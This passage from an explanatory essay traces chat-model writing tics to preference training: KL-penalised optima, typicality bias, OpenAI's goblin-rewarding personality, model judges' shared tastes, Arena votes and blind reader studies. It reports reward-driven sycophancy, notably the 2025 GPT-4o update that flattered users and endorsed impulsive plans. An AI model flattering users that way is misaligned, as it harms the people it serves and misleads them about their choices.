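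Developers often want optimisation to amplify a majority. If 60% of raters spot the correct answer to a question, users are better off with a model that gives it every time than with one that gives it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. In the Anthropic dataset they trained on, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise, which amplification removes as a majority vote would. But the formula contains only the score, so it treats a 60% majority for "underscore" over "show" exactly like a 60% majority for the right dosage, even though nobody gains from a model that always chooses the same one of two adequate words.

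The KL penalty is supposed to protect against this, but papers that use the same formula reach opposite conclusions about it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal model gives a probability above zero to every answer that had one in the starting model, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability of 0.0001% is also above zero, and a user would have to ask roughly a million times to see an answer that rare.

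With a small β, the optimum in RLHF usually has only one peak, so better optimisation makes the loss of variety worse. Textbooks often blame this loss on the direction in which RLHF measures the divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, explains that this version of the KL penalty tends to be "mode seeking", meaning that a model can concentrate on one likely kind of answer and ignore others. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition doesn't carry over well to large language models, because a flexible enough model can match an optimum with many peaks whichever way one measures the divergence.

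### From the optimum to a training run

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, and real training runs almost certainly stop well short of that. At a β of 0.02, an answer with a one-point lead in reward would gain odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1, and models don't behave like that. The table therefore shows the direction of the pressure and how steeply it can rise, but not how often a particular chat model will use a phrase.

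Best-of-N sampling, another way of using a reward model, tends to amplify a slight preference less. The model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so a bonus of a tenth of a point for a favoured phrase matters only when the leading answers are nearly tied. If sixteen answers are otherwise exactly tied and each has a 10% chance of containing the phrase, the winner will contain it 81% of the time. If their scores are spread over several points, the bonus will rarely change which answer wins. The KL-penalised optimum, by contrast, multiplies the phrase's odds by the same factor however much the rest of the answer varies.

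Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always favouring one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism, and tested them at intervals. The trained side became more dominant with more steps and with a weaker penalty, under supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF and DPO. It also spread to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words. A habit learned from feedback on one kind of task could presumably spread in the same way. But most of these runs used unanimous preferences, so they are better evidence of how a one-sided signal takes over than of how a 52% majority does.

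### Habits that come along with good answers

A phrase can also become more common when the reward model doesn't reward or penalise the phrase itself. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, at the optimum, any detectable behaviour becomes more frequent in answers to a request exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) across the starting model's answers to that request. This means that the behaviour tends to appear in answers with high rewards, for whatever reason.

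Suppose half of the starting model's answers are complete and half break off early, and the reward model scores complete answers one point higher. "Ultimately" appears in 30% of the complete answers and 10% of the others, so its overall rate is 20%. At a β of 0.1, practically all of the optimal model's answers are complete, so the rate rises to 30%, even though the reward model adds no points for the word itself.

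The example also shows that the word can't rise above its rate among high-scoring answers, because training doesn't change the relative odds of two answers with the same reward. This limit doesn't apply to a phrase that has its own bonus. Chance association can therefore explain why a chat model uses a word 50% more often than its starting model, but it doesn't explain well why a phrase goes from occasional to nearly universal, unless almost all the best answers already had it.

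The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the behaviour. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that show it. The factor is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so weak pressure mostly changes habits that the starting model already shows some of the time. Shapira's team tested the theory on sycophancy. They found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and caused drift in every configuration they tried. They conclude that optimisation pressure can amplify a bias but doesn't create one.

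### Typicality bias

A preference for one phrase could make a model overuse it, but it wouldn't explain why a model tells everyone the same joke about coffee. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a preference that applies to all text, called typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like and believe things that are familiar or easy to process, so raters should favour the more predictable of two equally good answers.

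To measure predictability, they use the log-probability that a base model gives to the answer, and they write the reward as

> r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

The first term is the answer's real usefulness. α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the request, so it cancels when one compares two answers. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

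> π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

A positive α makes γ greater than 1, so training sharpens the starting distribution as a lower sampling temperature would. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 2, these probabilities are squared and rescaled to about 66%, 24% and 11%. With a large γ, nearly every user gets the first joke. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for creative requests, where many answers are about equally good.

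The derivation uses π_ref both as the starting point and as the measure of typicality. In practice, RLHF usually starts from a fine-tuned model, which may already assign different probabilities to text than the base model does.

*Verbalized Sampling* takes its evidence from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer got the higher helpfulness rating more often than not. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. The estimates of α were a little smaller, at 0.46 to 0.49, across all 28,283 pairs after adjusting for correctness.

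This is good evidence that predictability goes with higher ratings. It is less certain that raters like predictability for its own sake, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a confused answer is likely to be both less predictable and less helpful. Length could also contribute, because words late in a long answer are often easier to predict from what came before. Another test in the paper doesn't rule out these explanations either. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and which of four preference datasets was used. One of those datasets has GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, so if this is a bias, human psychology isn't its only source.

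### How much sharpening does the measurement imply?

The estimate of 0.57 must be divided by T, the number of tokens in the answer, before it can serve as α in γ = 1 + α/β. The team fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is T times that average. Without the division, setting β to 0.1 would wrongly give an exponent of 6.7 and raise the first of the three jokes from 50% to 97%.

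HelpSteer's own average length would be the best figure to use. As a rough substitute, answers in UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, average 182 tokens in one recent study. With that length, α falls from 0.57 to about 0.003 and the exponent from 6.7 to 1.03, so the first joke's share would rise from 50% to 50.5%.

A rough calculation shows that the larger figure can't apply to whole answers. Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, often by around one unit. If α were 0.57 per unit, an answer with twenty more tokens than its rival would lose about eleven points of reward, and raters would almost never choose it. But raters choose longer answers slightly more often than shorter ones.

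This correction weakens the typicality theory but does not refute it. At a β of 0.001 the exponent is still about 4. The correction is also smaller for short answers. A joke of 15 tokens would have an exponent of 1.4 at a β of 0.1 and 2.9 at a β of 0.02, if the HelpSteer estimate holds for texts that short. So typicality bias could explain much of why models repeat jokes and metaphors, but much less of why their long essays resemble each other.

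Answers can also become more alike without any preference for typical text. A reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score, and at a small β the top-scoring answer takes nearly all the probability, even if its lead is accidental. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a second mechanism, which works even when the rewards are equal. Training reinforces an answer more strongly when the model produces it more often. If a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another 30% and a wrong one 10%, the first is reinforced twice as strongly as the second, and its lead grows. This effect weakens as the wrong answers disappear. A KL penalty also counteracts it, because under GX-Chen's formula equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other. The effect should therefore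 matter most when the penalty is weak.

Chat models don't inevitably give similar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models' answers can vary more than the human answers they are supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset.

### Words that began as rare

Sharpening makes likely text more likely, so it can't explain why chat models often use a word that the base model hardly ever used. If "complex" is a hundred times as likely as "nuanced" in some sentence, sharpening with an exponent of 2 makes it ten thousand times as likely. Typicality bias on its own would have made chat models' vocabulary plainer.

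A word like "underscore" therefore needs a reward of its own, though the reward can be small. Juzek and Ward found the word about 29 times as frequent in Llama 3.2's assistant version as in its base model. If preference training caused the whole increase, the formula implies that each use needed a reward of about 0.34 points at a β of 0.1, or 0.07 points at a β of 0.02. Raters would then have chosen the word 58% of the time in the first case and less than 52% in the second. An experiment would need many thousands of independent judgments to detect the smaller preference. Feedback could therefore explain the frequency of such words, but this explanation is hard to refute, because finding no preference in a few thousand ratings would be only weak evidence against it.

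RLHF also has difficulty with very rare words, because a model can learn only from answers that it produces. Llama's base version used "nuanced" so rarely that the word would appear once in roughly 8,000 answers of 200 words. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that training for reasoning tends to neglect rare solutions, even when they earn a reward, because the update multiplies existing probabilities. So RLHF probably can't make a word common if the model almost never uses it at the start. Something else has to make the word moderately common first, perhaps the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. DPO has less trouble with rare words, because its training pairs may come from other models that already use them.

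Chat models seem to reuse character names that are rare in human fiction. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), the favourites differ between models. Gemma favours "Elara", while some others prefer "Elias". If the names came from raters' taste for the familiar, one would expect common names and more agreement between models. They seem more likely to come from a small accidental advantage that training enlarged, or from something in each model's own training data.

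### Words that no rater rewarded

In extreme cases, preference training can promote a word that nobody preferred. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Llama 2 7B to rank sets of four responses about driving by how serious their physical consequences would be. On 600 sets that it hadn't seen, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, nearly every answer degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a fragment to which the base model had given an extremely low probability. The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models, though not always on a single token.

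The models collapsed because the ranking loss depends only on the differences between the responses' scores, so a change that lowers all the scores equally doesn't affect it. During training, the model's internal state shifted in the same direction for good and bad responses. In four of the collapsing runs, this shift lowered the log-probability of both by 15 to 65 units per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. The lost probability had to go to other tokens, and the shift happened to favour one of them. When the team added the shift to an untrained copy of the base model, that copy also collapsed, while random shifts of the same size didn't cause a collapse. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model's output stopped the repetition.

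This is an exception to the rule that optimisation only amplifies what the reward already favours. That rule holds for the ideal optimum, but a training algorithm can end up somewhere else. This is a poor explanation for "delve", though. Li's main runs scored each response by its average log-probability per token, which made the loss keep widening the gap until it reached about 42 units per token. Standard DPO sums over the whole response, so it stops widening the gap at about 0.3 units per token, and it did not collapse even with three times as much training. Standard DPO and supervised fine-tuning alone both produced smaller shifts of the same kind, but Li's team didn't test whether these make ordinary words more common in fluent text.

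*ECHO* also suggests why developers might not notice a tic. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen pairs most accurately tended to write worst according to two public reward models, with a correlation of about −0.78. Those reward models have their own biases, but some of the failures were obvious, and a developer who checked only ranking accuracy would have missed them.

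## How a rewarded habit spreads to later models

Outsiders can rarely trace a model's writing habit to its cause, because companies seldom publish the rewards they train with. In the best-documented exception, OpenAI's models began in late 2025 to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one reward and describes how it spread to settings where that reward never applied.

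### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming.

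The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) asked for a playful mentor who would enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

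The prompt explains some of this, since a model told to be playful will probably mention more goblins without any special training. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

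Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences in subject, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness, so the word could have become more common merely by appearing in playful answers. OpenAI draws a stronger conclusion, that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but it doesn't publish how much mentioning a goblin raised the reward.

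### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, use of the two words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it.

The habit can spread because the same network writes both Nerdy and ordinary answers, and nothing in the reward restricts a new habit to one kind. Suppose training triples the odds of "goblin" everywhere. The word might go from one in a hundred Nerdy answers to about three in a hundred, and from one in ten thousand ordinary answers to about three in ten thousand. Hardly any user of the ordinary model would notice the increase.

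A rewarded habit can also pass from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the answers it writes during reinforcement learning. Developers put some of those answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

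The fourth step matters most because the later model learns the word by imitating examples in its SFT data, so the word no longer has to raise scores as it did during reinforcement learning. The KL penalty doesn't discourage the habit either, because the later model's starting point now includes the goblins. If each generation tripled the odds of a word and passed the whole increase on, a word found in one answer in a thousand would be in about one in 38 after three generations. The loop could also help spread very rare words, which are hard to promote through reinforcement learning, because a word can become moderately common in one model and reach the next through its examples.

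OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

That increase is expected if the loop exists, but it doesn't prove that the SFT data caused it. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI identified the faulty reward, so the reward may also have affected the new model directly. To distinguish the two causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with the creatures filtered out of the examples and everything else unchanged, and it hasn't reported doing so.

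### The fix

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured them and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees tested that model in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the full instruction, which forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

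According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI posted on the code-sharing site GitHub days before the company explained it. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some of people's guesses about the cause, including one from the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought that a couple of raters must have been very fond of goblins and that training had overemphasised their feedback.

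The post's author then spent about an hour trying to produce goblins. In one test, the author asked five GPT models what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, ten times each, and got two goblins in fifty answers, neither from GPT-5.5. The author took the results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, but OpenAI's explanation soon pointed to a reward. Ten answers per model are far too few to detect a rare word reliably: a word that appears in one answer in a hundred will be missing from all ten about 90% of the time. Chatbot Arena had seen the rise in its own much larger traffic.

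Alexander was right about the kind of cause, since OpenAI attributes the goblins to a reward it designed for a personality. But OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model gave the scores, so he may have been wrong about the raters.

### From goblins to ordinary tics

The goblins are good evidence that a reward can turn an incidental word into a habit, and that the habit can persist outside the setting where the reward applied. OpenAI could examine the reward, whereas earlier researchers had to infer it.

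The investigation's findings are much weaker evidence about "delve" or "not X, but Y". The Nerdy reward was meant to make the model write in an unusual way, and it did so more than intended. Ordinary raters are supposed to choose the more helpful answer, and any preference they have for a word is probably slight. The investigation did not examine what these raters like.

Several companies' models share the same common tics, which one company's faulty reward can't easily explain unless the companies trained on one another's outputs. Some developers do train on other models' answers, as Ai2 did when it trained Olmo 3 on the answers of "teacher" models. Otherwise the tics need another shared source, which could be human raters or model raters with similar tastes. The evidence that model raters have similar tastes is better than one might expect.

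### Models as raters

In AI feedback, a model compares two answers or scores a single one. This is cheap and fast enough to collect millions of judgments. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, write that much of the training after pretraining now relies on these model judges and on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same request and learns from how each one scores relative to the rest.

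GRPO can be very sensitive to a judge's minor preferences. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a judge gives seven attempts 7.0 and an eighth 7.1 because it contains a phrase the judge favors. The eighth is about two and a half standard deviations above the average, exactly as it would be with a score of 8.0, so training reinforces it strongly. The phrase matters much less when the attempts differ in quality, but on easy requests they may all be about equally good.

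Kim and Choi tested how little a judge needs to pass on a preference. Their students were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, which wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student that had been given a favourite animal, either by a prompt ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The student's input never included the judge's prompt, and the task's rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. Each run was paired with another that started from the same weights but used a judge with a different favourite.

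After 80 training steps, the researchers compared the probabilities each student assigned to the two animals' names. They ran 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair, and discarded two as invalid. In 17 of the other 46, the probabilities had shifted towards the animal of the student's own judge by a statistically reliable amount. The effects were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two names by around 7%, and in several combinations the animal the student actually named didn't measurably change. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from the other model family.

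This suggests that filtering creature words out of the data may not be enough if a judge that favours creatures still gives the scores. Kim and Choi removed the preference from the reward by taking out only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared. OpenAI's fix changed both the data and the reward.

### What model judges prefer

A judge that prefers chat-model prose would pass that preference on to every model it helped to train. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested five models for this preference. The models saw pairs of descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model, and had to recommend one from each pair. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models saw every pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing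 who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the model-written text.

| Items | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human ones, so only the extra strength of the models' preference counts as a bias. For products, the models favored GPT-4's text by 2.1 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, while people favored the human text by 0.6.

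The human figures are rough, since only about six people judged each kind of item. They could also report no preference, while the models had to choose, which may make the percentages less comparable. GPT-4 wrote its product descriptions from a list of facts with all the "flavor text" removed, so the judges may have been drawn to plainer information as well as a familiar style.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from 21,828 individual choices to test whether each model was simply recognising its own work. For products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time, and text from the other four models 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time.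 Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts.

A preference shared by model judges is more worrying for training than a judge's preference for its own writing. A developer could address self-preference by using a judge from another company. That won't help if the judges share the same preferences, and models from different companies could then acquire similar habits without ever training on one another's text.

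The newest model in that experiment dates from 2024. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used more recent ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models wrote 100 short stories in total, which the study mixed with 100 human-written stories from a Reddit forum. Without knowing the stories' origin, 115 volunteers rated them from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. Llama 3.3 70B also rated them.

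The volunteers gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. They clearly preferred the models' stories only for authenticity and elaboration. Llama rated the models' stories higher on all eleven qualities. It gave them 4.90 for novelty, against 4.20 for the human stories, and gave every one of them a perfect 5 for creativity. The study calls this self-preference, but Llama had written none of the stories, so the preference looks more like the taste Żatuchin describes.

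The volunteers may have missed differences that other readers would see. Over 90% were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in either language. Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian, which may have removed some of what made them sound human. Each story also got only about two ratings.

In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts disagreed with a model judge more sharply. They ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI systems. But a Qwen model judging the reviews' overall usefulness gave the human ones an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's 2490, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would practically never win.

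All these experiments compared a model's text with a person's, which training seldom does. A judge in training usually compares two model answers, so a general preference for model prose gives it no reason to choose either. A chat model would have learned nothing from Llama's perfect scores for creativity, because every answer got the same reward. A preference for model prose affects training if it also favours the more mannered of two model answers.

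Model judges apparently favor formatting more than human readers do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation chat models use for headings, bullets and bold type. On 30 of the pairs, four of five model judges chose the markdown version nearly every time. One of two human annotators chose it 63% of the time, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. Two people and 30 pairs are weak evidence about readers in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues' larger group of human judges liked structured answers about as much as reward models did, so people's taste for formatting may depend heavily on the text.

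### Does training strengthen the taste?

If preference training also made models more strongly favor the prose it teaches them to write, each generation of judges would push the next further toward that prose. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for such a shift in preference in two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had a version of each model from every stage of training write very short stories and judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

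Training made the stories more predictable to other language models. But when asked which story was better, no trained judge favoured the more predictable one by even a percentage point more than its base model did. The experiment used only ten story prompts, so it could have missed a real increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. Other judging habits changed more, with Zephyr's judges coming to favour longer stories and OLMo-2's moving towards shorter ones.

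When asked which was more creative, both base models could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, though it did not have this problem when asked which was better.

These results are evidence against a feedback loop in which judges increasingly favor predictable text, at least in small models. They don't rule out a loop driven by length or formatting, and they don't show that the judges didn't already favor predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite an earlier finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges give higher scores than people do to text the models can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

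It is hard to say whether that is a fault, because predictable stories are often better. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, but failed because too many of the less predictable stories contradicted themselves. In one, a river shown on a map turns out not to have existed for centuries. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six of them.

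## The view that people like this style, and what reader studies show

According to the feedback explanation, the style is a mistake that training magnified. A developer could reply that the company asked people which answers they preferred and trained its model to write more answers like those, so the style isn't a mistake. The raters' choices are some evidence of what people like. Unpaid visitors to public voting sites also tend to choose long, well-formatted answers without knowing which model wrote them.

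The people who complain about the style may also be unusual. Someone who writes, edits or marks essays for a living probably reads more AI prose than most users do, and cares more about prose. Most users want practical help, such as instructions for descaling a kettle, and numbered steps make instructions easier to follow. If the critics are a small minority, training a model to please them could make it worse for nearly everyone else.

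The evidence for this argument is fairly good on length and layout, but much weaker on particular words and sentence patterns, which public votes have hardly tested.

### Votes between anonymous models

The largest public record of users' choices comes from Arena, the voting site that began as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, so a visitor can favour a company only by recognising how its model writes.

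The votes may also help produce the style. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some of its users' feedback with developers and tests their models before release.

The site's researchers first estimated the effect of style in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

> log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (weight × style difference, summed over the style features)

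The four style features are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Differences between two answers are relative, so 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the other answer has 20 tokens but for very little when it has 500. The researchers fitted the models' strengths and the features' weights to the votes at the same time, so a model's strength is the part of its results that the style features can't explain.

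| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS rescaled the features so that their weights could be compared. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes between equally strong models. An answer with one extra unit of lists would win only about 51%. The advantage for length is two and a half times the gap in Juzek and Ward's word experiment. If a reward model learned this advantage, the formula for RLHF's optimum would multiply the longer answer's odds by about 12 at a β of 0.1.

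The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the formula includes length. Long answers usually contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for long answers. This seems to conflict with the strong preference for structured answers that Bharadwaj's team found. Perhaps people want some structure but don't care a lot about the amount. Nearly all of Arena's models format their answers, so its votes mostly compare different amounts of formatting.

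Controlling for style changed the middle of the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found the style weights fairly stable over time.

None of this proves that voters like length for its own sake. LMSYS points out that longer answers may also be better, for instance because they explain the reasoning behind a solution. In the experiment by Bharadwaj's team, people mostly rejected padding.

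Arena's visitors come to the site to compare models, so they might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from people who were already using a chat app for their own purposes. The app occasionally showed them two unlabelled answers to their latest message, one from the model they had been using and one from a rival. About 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Answers with more formatting also won more often. The preference for long, formatted answers therefore isn't confined to hobbyists, although these users weren't typical of the public either, since 89% had a degree.

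Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may unconsciously take the delay as a sign of a more thorough answer. Hardly anyone enjoys waiting, so if that is right, people can vote for answers because of a feature they would rather do without. They might choose some longer answers for the same reason.

Tone matters much less than length. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to Arena's formula in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a Gemini model to label the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But the models that gave them may also have been stronger or wordier, and in the fitted formula every tone had less than a fifth of the weight of length. Emoji had a very small negative weight.

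A developer can still gain by aiming for votes. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the ranking after this correction. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added Meta's downloadable version to the site separately.

Arena defends rewarding style because a chat model has to communicate well, and formatting and prose are part of that. The company worries more that an attractive answer can hide mistakes. In 2026 it had AI search agents check more than two million factual claims from models' answers. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate than others. This isn't surprising, because people can tell whether an answer is pleasant to read but often can't tell whether it is correct.

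Arena's votes have a more basic limit as evidence about the tics themselves, because both answers come from chat models. If both contain "not just X, but Y", the voter can't choose an answer without it, and Arena's formula has no term for such phrases. Creative writing was about 12% of the requests in LMArena's 2025 data, against 26% for coding, so most voters probably weren't judging prose. The style that wins also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company stopped correcting its search rankings for style by default in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently.

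The changelog also contains a sign that familiarity helps. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that a model had an advantage if the same company's models had written the earlier answers in the chat. Users may like a conversation to continue in the style they are used to, or models may be better at continuing text written by models from the same company.

### Approval at once and approval later

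Voters judge a single answer shortly after seeing it. OpenAI has described a case in which this kind of approval was a poor guide. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that led it to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later decided that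 this was the wrong call.

The case is useful because the company had both kinds of evidence in advance, and the few experts who felt vaguely uneasy were right. It also shows that a developer may not accept its users' ratings as defining what those users want.

The withdrawal doesn't show that the same people changed their minds, because OpenAI doesn't report whether the users who liked the update in the trial later came to dislike it, and the loudest complaints may have come from others. Flattery is also more harmful than too many bullet points. A model that encourages someone to stop taking their medicine does damage even if that person keeps giving it a thumbs-up, whereas it is hard to see how a stylistic tic harms a reader who never minds it. The withdrawal is therefore a reason to distrust instant ratings of prose style, but it doesn't show how people would have rated the style after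 more time with it.

### Lay readers and trained writers

Blind reader studies address the question more directly because they can compare AI prose with human prose. In the most informative one, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task and instructions. In a second condition, which covered 30 of the authors, they first fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of the author it was to imitate.

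Two groups then compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The first was the 28 writers who had written the human passages, none of whom judged their own. They had training at the level of a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. The second was 516 college-educated people recruited online. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

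| AI passage | Judged on | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted | Likeness to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | Likeness to the author | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted text are calculated from the study's odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The paper reports a ratio of 0.13 for the trained writers' judgments of quality and describes it as roughly an eightfold preference for human text. But this ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals the square of the ordinary odds. (The paper's ratio of 1.87 for fine-tuned text, for example, corresponds to a predicted share of only 58%.) So the trained writers preferred the human passage by a little under three to one, which is still a large margin.

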